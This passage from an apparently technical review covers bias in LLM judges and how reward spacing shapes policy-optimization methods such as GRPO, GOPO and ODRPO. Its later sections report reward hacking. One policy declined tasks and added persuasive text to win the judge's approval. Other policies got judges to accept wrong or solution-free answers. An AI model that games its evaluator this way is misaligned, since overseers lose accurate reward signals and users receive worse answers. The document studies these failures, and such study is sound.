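One solution is to assume that most criteria are fair and choose the shift that minimizes the total absolute bias. In this example, that means subtracting the median bias, which is 0, so the method gets the right answer. It would fail if the judge overrated long answers on most criteria. True biases of 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 would become −0.5, −0.5, 0, 0 and 0, and the two fair criteria would seem to penalize long answers.

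Other researchers first estimate θ from all the items, then re-estimate it to allow for the items the test flags, and repeat until the list of flagged items stops changing. *Assessing the effect of child’s gender on their father–mother perception* uses this approach for a questionnaire on children's quality of life. But Wallin and Huang warn that a stable list does not prove that the remaining items are fair.

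The difference between two items' biases doesn't depend on the anchor, so a developer could learn from the judge's ratings alone that the judge favours long answers more on style than on accuracy, but not whether either rating is fair. To find that out, the developer needs independent scores for some responses, such as experts' grades or the results of a program that checks answers.

Independent scores can share the judge's bias. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, classifiers that saw only surface form did best at predicting the human votes in MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations. People may have favoured longer answers regardless of quality, or the longer answers may often have been better. Attempts to remove the effect of length from the labels can also overcorrect. In RewardBench, the shorter response is the correct choice in 59.7% of pairs.

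Noise in the independent scores creates a different problem when one group is better than the other. Suppose true quality averages 1 for long answers and 0 for short ones, and half of the variation in experts' grades within each group is noise. Among answers with a grade of 0.5, the long ones have an average true quality of 0.75 and the short ones 0.25. A fair judge would rate the long ones higher, and the regression would wrongly show a bias. Developers can reduce this problem by averaging several experts' grades.

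The independent scores must also cover everything the judge should reward. If experts grade only accuracy, and long answers are more complete than short ones of equal accuracy, a judge that rightly rewards completeness will appear to favour length.

### Language models on a human scale

*Rating the Raters* fixed each comment's hatefulness and each question's difficulty at the values from human ratings, then estimated how nine language models differed. All nine had lower severity than the median human rater, so they labelled comments as hateful more readily.

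The researchers then added a term for each combination of question and model, to test whether a model was stricter on some questions than its overall severity implied. Thirty of these 90 terms were significant. Every model was more lenient than expected in applying the overall hate speech label, and the models were generally stricter on dehumanization, violence and genocide. A single correction for severity would therefore leave errors in both directions.

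The test closest to comparing kinds of response measured whether ratings depended on whom a comment targeted. Across 14 identity groups, the effect was significant in 82 of the 126 combinations of group and model. At the same human score, every model was more likely to give a high hatefulness rating if the comment was about Muslims. Most models were less likely to do so if it was about gay people. For comments about Black people, the more capable models were generally less likely to give a high rating, and the less capable ones were more likely to.

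Chance can't explain these counts, since even a lenient 10% significance level would produce only about 9 false positives among the 90 terms and 13 among the 126. But the results show bias relative to human ratings, so if the raters underrated hatred of Muslims, a model that rated it correctly would also have a significant term.

### Showing the judge the same response twice

Developers can avoid the anchor problem by keeping the response the same and changing something irrelevant to its quality. Any consistent change in the rating is then a bias.

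*Rating the Raters* did this by reversing the order of the ten questions. The effect was significant only for the four least capable of the nine models, and all four became stricter. The odds ratios ranged from 1.31 for MiniMax M2.5 to 1.84 for GPT-OSS 120B. A ratio of 1.84 means that the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring ratings were 1.84 times as high in the original order as in the reversed one.

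Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four LLM judges compare pairs of news summaries in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the summaries reversed the choice in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. The judges usually favoured the summary printed next to the article, whether that summary came first or second.

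Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested whether telling a judge who produced a piece of work changes its scores. Ten language models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a shared pool of 200, and then rated selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria. The elements were already written, so a judge could not recognize its own writing style. The prompt described a selection either as the judge's own or as another language model's. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own than when labelled as another model's, and all ten judges gave higher scores with the "own" label. Six judges scored selections higher with the "own" label, and lower with the other label, than with no label.

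Authorship labels can lower scores as well as raise them. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals on a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised novelty ratings by 0.24 points but lowered feasibility ratings by 0.12. Developers can avoid this bias by leaving authorship out of the prompt.

The actual source of a selection had almost no effect in the label experiment (0.02 points). This is weak evidence against self-preference, because Chae and colleagues had paired each judge's own selections with others that the same judge had rated about equally without labels. If a judge overrated all its own selections, this matching would hide it. They use the result only to check that the matching worked.

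Length is harder to test this way because lengthening a response also changes its content. *A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026) comes close by padding answers with mostly filler. Three judges preferred the padded versions, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44, while Claude slightly preferred the originals, at −0.12. All four chose complete answers over truncated ones 88% to 100% of the time, so the three that preferred padding did so even though they could recognize missing content.

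### Estimates without an independent measure of quality

Other studies report differences between kinds of response without an outside measure of quality. In Zarei and colleagues' first comparison, the longer summary won 74% of the pairs with a clear winner. When they held every summary to about 10% of its article's length, the longer one won 57%. Length control removed most of the advantage, but the longer drafts may have contained more of the important facts, so the drop could reflect a real difference in quality as well as a bias towards length.

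Raw differences can also be misleading about self-preference. In Chae and colleagues' study, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections when they were unlabeled, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. A statistical model that adjusted for each judge's severity and the average rating of each model's selections still estimated a self-preference of 0.18 points. Excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same few scores reduced the estimate to 0.003. These adjustments treat the judges' shared opinion as the measure of quality, so they would miss a bias they all share.

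Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, try to estimate several biases and the quality of the evaluated models together. For two models A and B, they use

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_A − θ_B + γ + λ_A − λ_B)))

where γ is the advantage of being shown first and λ is the judge's affinity for a model. They also add a term for length. They fitted the method to GPT-4's comparisons and ratings on MT-Bench.

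The estimated affinity for models from GPT-4's own provider was 0.411, so GPT-4 would choose such a model over an equally good rival 60% of the time. The length effect was 0.163 per standard deviation, with a 95% interval from 0.058 to 0.268. The estimated position effect was −0.165, which favours the second response. Its printed interval, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero, but the plus sign is probably a misprint because an interval centred on the estimate would end at about −0.077. Adjusting for these effects changed the order of about one in ten pairs of models.

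The affinity estimate has no interval, and it is subject to the anchor problem. If all the verdicts come from GPT-4, raising the quality of every model from its provider by 0.411 and removing the affinity term would give the same predictions. The fitting method penalizes large parameters, which selects one of these solutions but does not show that it is the true one. Removing an unfair advantage should lower the estimates for models from the judge's provider, but they rose the most, which the other adjustments may explain. Independent scores for some responses, or verdicts from judges known to be neutral, would make the affinity estimate more convincing.

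The size of a length effect also depends on how researchers define it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which also uses MT-Bench, reports a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested. This estimate is on a different scale from Katoch and colleagues', so the two don't directly conflict. The researchers warn that they used only one rubric and one definition of length bias, and that judges may still be biased on other tasks.

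### Stable scores that miss changes in quality

A judge that gave every response a 3 would pass every test for differential item functioning (DIF), so invariance is useful only in a judge whose scores also change when quality does.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* measures both properties with small edits to scientific claims. Edits to formatting, tone or word order should not change a judge's verdict. Other edits should change it because they make the sentence claim more than the evidence supports, for example by deleting "may" or extending a result to a larger population. Three people who didn't know which version was the original decided whether each edit changed how much the sentence claimed, so the study has an independent standard for whether quality changed.

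The seven judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed them after 31.9% of the harmful ones. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56.1% of the harmful edits. Judges detected edits that made a claim cover more cases (38.3%) more often than edits that made it more certain (26.2%), and they detected the removal of a hedge only 21% of the time. A writer could therefore often make a claim sound more certain than the evidence allows without losing score.

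The study has no result for length, because the annotators could not agree on whether padding and elaboration changed what a sentence claimed. It also counts a change only when the judge's written grade crosses a cutoff, which the researchers set so that each judge kept its verdict after at least 90% of the harmless edits. Some missed edits may have shifted a judge's rating probabilities without changing its verdict, and an expected score could register those shifts. Testing this would require the token probabilities for both versions of each claim. The test would have to include the harmless edits, because an expected score would also register more of those.

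## When policy optimization uses score differences and when it uses only ranks

Uneven spacing between expected scores affects training only if the training method uses the size of score differences. A method that uses only the order of the scores would give the same result with latent quality θ in place of the expected score E, as long as better responses always score higher.

In best-of-N selection, the simplest such method, the policy writes N responses to a prompt and developers keep the one with the highest score. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses only the ranking of the scores to derive how the average quality of the selected response changes with N, so the result holds for any strictly increasing transformation of the scores.

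Spacing can still matter if developers combine scores before choosing, as Kwok and colleagues do by averaging over several criteria. Stretching the top of one criterion's scale could then change the winner. The order of pairs like the invented responses A and C also depends on how far apart the categories are.

### Advantages within a group

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, compares several responses to the same prompt. The policy writes a group of G responses, each response i gets a reward rᵢ, and the algorithm computes its advantage:

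Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and responses with negative advantages less likely, and a larger advantage has a stronger effect. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that the advantages stay the same if developers add a constant to every reward or multiply every reward by the same positive number. GRPO would therefore work the same way whether scores run from 1 to 10 or, as in Lee and colleagues' method, from −1 to 1.

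A curved transformation does change the advantages. The table compares them for four responses, using the expected-score curve with thresholds of −2, −1, 1 and 2.

| Quality θ | Expected score | Advantage with θ as the reward | Advantage with E as the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | −1.34 | −1.41 |
| 1 | 3.63 | −0.45 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 4.67 | 1.34 | 1.24 |

The distortion is mild in this group. The signs and the order are the same, and the gap between the best two responses shrinks from 0.89 to 0.66.

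In other groups, the curve can change the sign of an advantage. Suppose a group has three responses at θ = 0, 2 and 4.4, with expected scores of 3.00, 4.25 and 4.91. The middle response is slightly below the group's mean quality but above its mean expected score. GRPO would therefore make it less likely with θ as the reward (advantage −0.07) and more likely with E (advantage 0.25).

Groups of two are an exception. Vojnovic and Yun show that the better of the two responses always gets an advantage of 1 and the other −1, however far apart their rewards are. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, note that a bonus for differing from each other has no effect here, because both responses get the same bonus and it cancels.

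### When every response scores near the top

Dividing by the standard deviation matters most when all the scores are close together. Four responses at θ = 3, 4, 5 and 6 differ in quality as much as the four in the table, but their expected scores are 4.67, 4.87, 4.95 and 4.98. The standard deviation of these scores is 0.12, compared with 0.63 for those in the table.

Without the division, the second group would have about a fifth as much influence on training as the first. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves the division out, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this omission as the change that alters the training objective. The division gives both groups the same overall influence, but the spacing within the second group is still distorted. Its advantages are −1.63, 0.02, 0.68 and 0.93, so GRPO strongly discourages the worst response and barely distinguishes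 the best two.

The division also magnifies errors. Suppose four equally good responses score 4.97, 4.98, 4.98 and 4.99 because of small differences in formatting. Their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, which are as large as if the responses differed greatly in quality. If the developers used the most likely rating instead, all four would get a 5 and the formula would give 0/0. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that software then sets the advantages to zero or skips the group. Expected scores rarely tie, so developers can train on groups that whole-number ratings would leave out, but this helps only if the small differences reflect quality.

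*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's updates for a given prompt. The bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so if the errors stay the same size, halving the rewards' standard deviation quadruples the bound.

Experiments on removing the division have had mixed results:

- *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing it improved both the quality and the diversity of responses when a learned reward model gave finely graded, noisy scores. It made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise.
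- *AlphaBet* (2026) describes training a model to forecast events, using scoring rules that give the best average reward for honest probabilities. With the division, the model's probabilities became too extreme and its scores got worse, but its most likely outcome was right about as often.
- *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that if the reward is the share of 40 people who named an item, one person's vote can have as much influence as a unanimous one. One training run with such rewards diverged. But in another, which also controlled the length of the output, training was stable and the division helped.

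The *AlphaBet* result is the most relevant to spacing because its scoring rules depend on exact differences in reward. Changing those differences made the probabilities worse but had little effect on which outcome the model ranked first.

### The exponential effect of score gaps

Developers often penalize a policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y from the new policy π. With a penalty of weight β, training maximizes

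average reward − β · KL(π, π_ref)

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise this total. That requires r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to be the same for every response, which gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The odds between two responses therefore equal their odds under the reference policy multiplied by exp(difference in reward/β). The table shows this multiplier for each step of θ when the reward is the expected score and β is 0.1.

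| Step in θ | Increase in expected score | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.63 | 557 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.62 | 477 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.42 | 66 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.20 | 7.5 |

If the reward rose over the same total range in equal steps, each step would multiply the odds by 107. Doubling both the scores and β would leave the policy unchanged, so developers can compensate for a linear stretch by changing β, but no single value of β can compensate for unequal steps.

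The curve may still be useful. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) considers two responses that people would prefer to a reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. With β = 1 and the log-odds of being preferred as the reward, training multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by ten, although people might hardly notice the difference if the reference is already good. Using the logarithm of the preference probability instead reduces this factor to 1.01. In experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, this reward gave higher win rates at the same KL divergence.

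The flat top of the expected-score curve might likewise reduce a policy's incentive to pursue improvements that the judge can't measure well. But the curve is symmetrical, so the step from θ = −4 to −3 also multiplies the odds by only 7.5, and the policy has little incentive to improve its worst responses. Wang and Nagpal's transformation, by contrast, stays almost linear at the low end.

Even with a penalty, GRPO does not exactly follow the exponential formula. Vojnovic and Yun show that it converges to a different policy because it normalizes the rewards and because its usual penalty affects the updates differently from the KL divergence above. The formula does hold if GRPO subtracts the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation and uses the ordinary KL penalty.

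### Replacing scores with ranks

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, remove score differences from GRPO altogether. Their reason is that developers usually train reward models on choices between two responses, so the models should be better at ordering responses than at measuring the distance between them. Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO) ranks the responses in a group from 1 (best) to G and sets

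A = 2 − (rank − 1) · 4/(G − 1)

In a group of four, the advantages are always 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) proposes a similar method that uses ranks alone for tasks without a checkable answer and combines ranks with a rule-based reward for other tasks.

Choi, Saha and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on summarization, chat and instruction following. Each training step used 128 prompts and eight responses per prompt. GPT-5 then compared GOPO's responses with GRPO's on five criteria, and the response that was better on more criteria won. For the largest model, GOPO won 52–61% of comparisons on summaries, depending on the training step and sampling temperature. On chat it won 46–59%, and more than half in 17 of the 24 settings. GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

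Larger updates may explain some of this speed. The average squared advantage in a group of eight is 1.71 for GOPO and 1 for GRPO, so the same KL penalty restrains GOPO less. Choi, Saha and colleagues report that GOPO's policies moved away from the reference faster, but their main comparisons are at the same number of training steps rather than the same distance from the reference. The rewards came from models trained on human preferences, so the results may not carry over to expected scores from a judge model.

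### The spacing that ranks impose

With ranks, GOPO no longer depends on the spacing of the scores, but it still makes an interval assumption, because it has to give each response a numerical advantage and equally spaced ranks are also a choice of spacing.

That spacing depends on what the policy tends to write. If a response scores higher than a share q of the policy's responses, then on average (G − 1)(1 − q) of the other responses in its group score higher than it. Substituting this into the formula gives an average advantage of 4q − 2. The difference between two responses' average advantages is therefore four times the share of the policy's responses that score between them.

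Suppose the quality θ of a policy's responses follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About 34% of responses fall between θ = 0 and 1, 14% between 1 and 2, and 2% between 2 and 3. Moving up through these three intervals adds 1.37, 0.54 and 0.09 to the average rank-based advantage, but 0.63, 0.62 and 0.42 to the expected score. Ranks therefore distort equal steps in θ much more than expected scores do here. The spacing of the rank-based advantages will also change during training as the policy's responses improve.

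Where θ and E disagree, ranks can also produce a result that matches neither. In the group with θ values of 0, 2 and 4.4, GOPO gives the middle response an advantage of exactly 0, and would do so wherever that response fell between the other two.

In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) explicitly choose how to space rewards. Their reward is q, the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than the given response. *InfAlign* (2024) proves that any strictly increasing transformation of the score leaves q unchanged. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a response at q = 0.9 over one at q = 0.5 by e⁴, or about 55, whatever their original scores.

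Developers could use another increasing function of q instead. With log q as the reward, the exponential formula becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · q^(1/β)

This is the same as best-of-N selection, because a response is selected if all N − 1 others score lower, which has probability q^(N−1). With β = 0.1, N is 11. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, but it produces the same policy as training on a reward that falls by the same amount each time q halves.

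Matrenok and colleagues show that, for a class of increasing functions of q that are finite at q = 1, the optimal policy hardly depends on the choice of function when β is small enough. Training may not reach that optimum, and log q gave slightly worse results than q in their preliminary experiments. In some settings, their method needs very little information from the scores. On one chat dataset, the reported models were trained with a single reference response per prompt, so the estimated q was 1 if the training response scored at least as high as the reference and 0 otherwise. The dataset's responses came from a stronger model than the one being trained, which probably made this crude comparison more useful.

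### Splitting a rating into thresholds

In *ODRPO*, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) address a different weakness of GRPO, that one erroneous rating changes the advantages of the whole group. They had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge rate eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts, 16 times per response. The median of Kendall's W, which is 1 if the judge orders the responses identically every time, was only 0.614.

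Their method, Ordinal Decomposition for Robust Policy Optimization (ODRPO), treats a rating as a series of pass-or-fail tests:

1. For each rating k, check whether each response got k or higher.
2. Find the share of the group that passed, μ_k.
3. Subtract μ_k from 1 for each response that passed and from 0 for each that failed, then divide by the standard deviation, √(μ_k(1 − μ_k)). Tests that every response passes or fails contribute nothing.
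4. Add up the results for each response over all values of k.

The table shows what happens when a judge mistakenly gives a 1 to a response that deserves a 3.

| Ratings | GRPO advantages | ODRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 4, 5 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 | −2.31, 0, 0, 2.31 |
| 1, 4, 4, 5 | −1.67, 0.33, 0.33, 1.00 | −5.77, 1.15, 1.15, 3.46 |

The error cuts GRPO's gap between a 4 and a 5 from 1.41 to 0.67, while ODRPO's gap stays at 2.31. But ODRPO penalizes the misjudged response much more, because that response now fails three tests that the others pass.

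This example also shows that ODRPO has not discarded the spacing of the ratings. Moving from 1 to 4 counts three times as much as moving from 3 to 4 would with the same pass rates. The objective that Patel and colleagues derive for large groups, for each prompt, is

J = (2/π) · Σ Δ_k · arcsin(√P_k)

where P_k is the policy's probability of getting k or higher and Δ_k is the distance between ratings k − 1 and k, which is 1 for whole numbers. Adding a category between 4 and 5 would therefore give that part of the scale more weight. The formula extends a result from *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) for rewards that are only 0 or 1. The arcsine adds another kind of spacing, since raising P_k from 90% to 100% adds about three times as much to J as raising it from 50% to 60%.

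Patel and colleagues also tried weights that emphasize tests passed by about half of the group. They trained two policies on ratings from 1 to 10 and evaluated them on factual grounding, chat and instruction following. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average score rose from 0.469 with GRPO to 0.478 with unweighted ODRPO and 0.481 with the best weights. For Qwen3-4B, it rose from 0.442 with GRPO to 0.449 with weighted ODRPO. These gains are small. On the chat benchmark, weighted ODRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate by 1.2 percentage points, but with 805 prompts the standard error of a single win rate is about 1.8 points.

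The largest relative gain was 14.8% on factual grounding, over MaxRL, which divides by the mean reward instead of the standard deviation. MaxRL scored well below GRPO on that benchmark, and ODRPO's improved score of 0.163 was still lower than GRPO's 0.190. Patel and colleagues also acknowledge that their best weights and a further normalization across each batch break the conditions under which J is the exact objective.

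Developers could adapt ODRPO to token probabilities by replacing each pass or fail at threshold k with the judge's probability of giving a rating of k or higher, since the expected score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities for ratings 2 to K. However, Patel and colleagues tested only sampled ratings. Dividing by the standard deviation of these probabilities could also magnify tiny differences between them, as it does in GRPO.

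### Responses in the wrong order

Using only ranks doesn't correct a score that puts a worse response above a better one. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on training reward models for translation, warns that any such inversion within a group gives GRPO a misleading training signal.

Using ranks can increase the harm from small errors that reverse the order of two responses. Suppose a judge scores a long answer 0.01 points above a slightly better short one, in a group of eight whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.63. The two answers' advantages differ by 0.02 with GRPO, but by 0.57 with GOPO if their ranks are adjacent. Ranks do limit the effect of large errors. If a judge greatly overrates one response in a group of eight, that response's advantage can reach 2.65 with GRPO but never exceeds 2 with GOPO.

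*G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reward model scores a wrong answer highest, so GOPO gives that answer the maximum advantage of 2. The paper's method ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, then orders each group by the reward model's score, which lowers the wrong answer's advantage to −0.4. Responses that tie on both measures share their average rank, which prevents arbitrary differences between them.

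They also compared ranks and score differences using the same reward model. Averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, accuracy was 37.1% with GOPO and 36.4% with GRPO, a small difference for a single training run. Accuracy rose to 42.1% when responses were ranked by correctness first, while the best weighted sum of correctness and the reward model's score reached 39.5% with GRPO. Adding correctness as independent evidence for the ranking therefore helped much more than replacing score differences with ranks.

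Even G3PO depends on the reward model to order answers when all of them are correct or all are incorrect. When Pronesti and colleagues trained three times as long, the average reward-model score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and responses became 1.9 times as long, but accuracy fell from 78.1% to 77.6%.

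## How the score behaves while a policy is trained on it

An expected score can lose its connection with quality during training, as the reward-model score did in Pronesti and colleagues' longer run. This can happen even if an item response model fitted the judge's ratings well before training.

The fitted curve only describes the responses that developers used to estimate it. If the quality of those responses was normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, only about 2% of them were above θ = 2. Once the policy's average reaches 2, half of its responses are in that region, where developers had very few examples for estimating the curve.

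Training also favours high scores whether they come from the quality people care about, another quality the judge rewards, or an error by the judge. The policy often changes most in whatever it can vary most easily.

### A policy that improves mostly in style

Suppose a judge rates responses on a blend of accuracy and style, θ = 0.7 × accuracy + 0.3 × style, with thresholds of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Between θ = −2 and θ = 2, the expected score is close to 3 + 0.625θ. Among the starting policy's responses to a prompt, accuracy and style are independent and normally distributed with means of 0. Style has a variance of 1, but accuracy has a variance of only 0.01 because the policy tends to make the same mistakes every time.

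By the exponential formula for a KL penalty of weight β, training to the optimum raises the mean of each component by its variance times its weight in the reward, divided by β:

- accuracy rises by 0.01 × 0.7 × 0.625 / β = 0.0044/β
- style rises by 1 × 0.3 × 0.625 / β = 0.1875/β

The judge gives accuracy more than twice the weight of style, but style rises 43 times as much. A smaller β lets the policy move further:

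| | Accuracy | Style | Judge's θ | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 3.19 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.04 | 1.88 | 0.59 | 3.37 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.09 | 3.75 | 1.19 | 3.74 |

The expected score rises by 0.74 points while accuracy barely moves.

Developers could easily miss this risk when they validate the judge. In a dataset of responses from many models, accuracy and style might vary equally and correlate at 0.6, because better models tend to be better at both. The judge's θ would then correlate at 0.96 with accuracy. Among this policy's responses to a single prompt, θ's correlation with accuracy is only 0.23, even before training starts.

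The same formula applies to the judge's errors. If a confident tone makes the judge overrate a response, tone is another component of the score that the policy can raise. Errors that change each time the judge rates the same response are less harmful, because they don't consistently favor any kind of response.

### Checkpoints as groups

A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved at one point in training. Developers can treat the responses from two checkpoints as two groups and test for differential item functioning, as they would with long and short answers. They check whether equally good responses get the same ratings at both checkpoints.

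In the example, suppose accuracy is the quality that matters. At any given accuracy, responses from the policy trained with β = 0.05 have 3.75 more units of style on average, which adds 1.13 to the judge's θ. That increase in θ accounts for about 0.70 of the 0.74-point rise in the expected score. The bias is uniform here, but it would be non-uniform if, for example, fluent writing hid errors in weak answers and made little difference to good ones.

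If developers also value style, the rise is partly a real improvement. They therefore have to decide what counts as quality before they run the test.

### A rising score and a stronger judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used expected scores from small judges as the reward and had a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, rate the policies at successive checkpoints. They first had gpt-oss-120b rate about 164,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 9, then trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its ratings. Some of the smaller judges gave a rating immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. They then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges, using GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

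With judges that rated immediately, most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them. By the end of training, gpt-oss-120b's ratings of all these policies had fallen from their peak. Larger judges delayed the fall, but adding a KL penalty did not prevent it.

Agreement with gpt-oss-120b before training poorly predicted which judges would cause this problem. A 14-billion-parameter judge that rated immediately had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.878, slightly higher than the 0.859 of a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first. Yet only policies trained with the smaller judge kept improving in gpt-oss-120b's ratings.

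Even those ratings were misleading. Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from one of these policies and found that the policy consistently declined the task and added text to persuade the judge that declining was correct. They tried several changes to gpt-oss-120b's prompt, but the model still failed to detect the tactic. A different judge, GPT-4.1, preferred this policy's creative writing to a baseline model's about 90% of the time. A stronger judge can share the weakness that the policy exploits, so it is not a safe source of independent scores.

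### Wrong answers that judges learn nothing from

Mathematics problems avoid this difficulty because a program can check the final answer. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, October 2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on school mathematics problems, using eight judges in 12 policy–judge pairs. Each judge was asked whether the final answer was correct, without seeing the correct answer, and the reward came from its relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

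Before training, Wang set a cutoff for each judge at which it accepted 80% of correct answers. Wang then kept that cutoff fixed and tracked the share of wrong answers the judge accepted. The table shows four of the pairs.

| Judge | Policy | Wrong answers accepted, start | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Accuracy on new problems, start | Accuracy on new problems, step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
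| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 43% | 99% | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 22% | 54% | 61% | 61% |

This is close to a test for differential item functioning between checkpoints, because it compares how often a judge accepts wrong answers from different stages of training. With the 0.5B policy, the log-odds of accepting a wrong answer rose by 2.8 for the 3B judge and 1.5 for the 7B judge. But wrong answers vary in quality. The 7B judge accepted one in which every step was right except the final addition. If such answers became more common, part of the increase would reflect better reasoning.

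Wang counts exploitation as starting when a judge accepts 30% of the wrong answers it would have rejected at the start. This took between 13 and 49 steps on average, depending on the judge–policy pair. By steps 101–150, the share had reached 37% to 99%. The share tended to be lower for judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers before training, with a Spearman correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Judge size alone did not predict this share well. With the 0.5B policy, the final share was 37% for a 7B Qwen judge and 85% for a 7B OLMo judge. Twelve pairs were too few to establish what determines how quickly exploitation starts.

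Wang also trained both policies with the correct answers as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so the training method could improve that policy when the reward was accurate. The smaller policy did not improve detectably with either reward.

### Predicting the first exploit

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (November 2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin studied a cruder exploit, in which a response contains no solution but some judges accept it as correct. Their starting policy wrote only 19 such responses in 174,760, so they added 14 patterns of this kind to its fine-tuning data, each making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. The main experiment had 36 GRPO runs with seven judges, including three control runs without the patterns.

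Their predictor, exposure, is the number of times per training step that the judge would reward a pattern at the start:

exposure = responses per step × share that contain the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of responses and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A pattern that appears in 4% of responses and is accepted 20% of the time has an exposure of 2.0, so the policy should exploit this second pattern later, if at all.

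A pattern counted as exploited when the share of outputs that contained it, were wrong and were accepted by the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. It had the highest acceptance rate in six of those runs and was the policy's most frequent pattern in two. The time until a pattern was exploited was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure. In six further runs with only two added patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the data, exposure again predicted which pattern was exploited first every time.

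Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. When most responses in a group fail, an accepted one scores far above the group average and gets a large advantage. Lyu and colleagues calculate that this advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

The experiment does not show how often these exploits would arise without the added examples, and the three control runs had none in 300 steps. Exposure at the start doesn't predict what happens later. In several runs, a pattern the judge accepted more often replaced the first one, so developers would have to remeasure exposure as the policy changes.

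The two studies seem to disagree about whether an accurate judge is safer. In Wang's runs, more discriminating judges accepted fewer wrong answers by the end, but in Lyu and colleagues' runs, a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not help predict exploitation. The kinds of exploit may explain the difference. Wang's policies wrote plausible solutions with mistakes, which resemble the answers in an ordinary accuracy test. Such a test includes almost no responses that lack a solution.

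Both studies used yes-or-no judgements. For an expected score, developers could replace the acceptance rate in the exposure formula with the amount by which a pattern's score exceeds the group average, but neither study tested this.

### A reward that stayed calibrated on mixed problems

A reward can keep its accuracy during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (November 2026), Agnihotri and Kapoor trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with GRPO and checked all 25,600 training responses in each run against the answer key. Their 26-billion-parameter reward model gives a probability that the final answer is correct. They averaged this probability over both orders of the two options, adjusted it using 1,024 labelled responses from other models, and then kept the adjustment fixed. For comparison, they trained the same policy with a token-probability judge built on the same underlying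 model and adjusted with the same labels.

Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual share of correct answers. It was 0.074 for their reward and 0.141 for the token-probability judge. Their reward was too low by 0.04 to 0.06 on average, but this gap stayed nearly constant over the 100 training steps. The gap for the token-probability judge was about twice as large.

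| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
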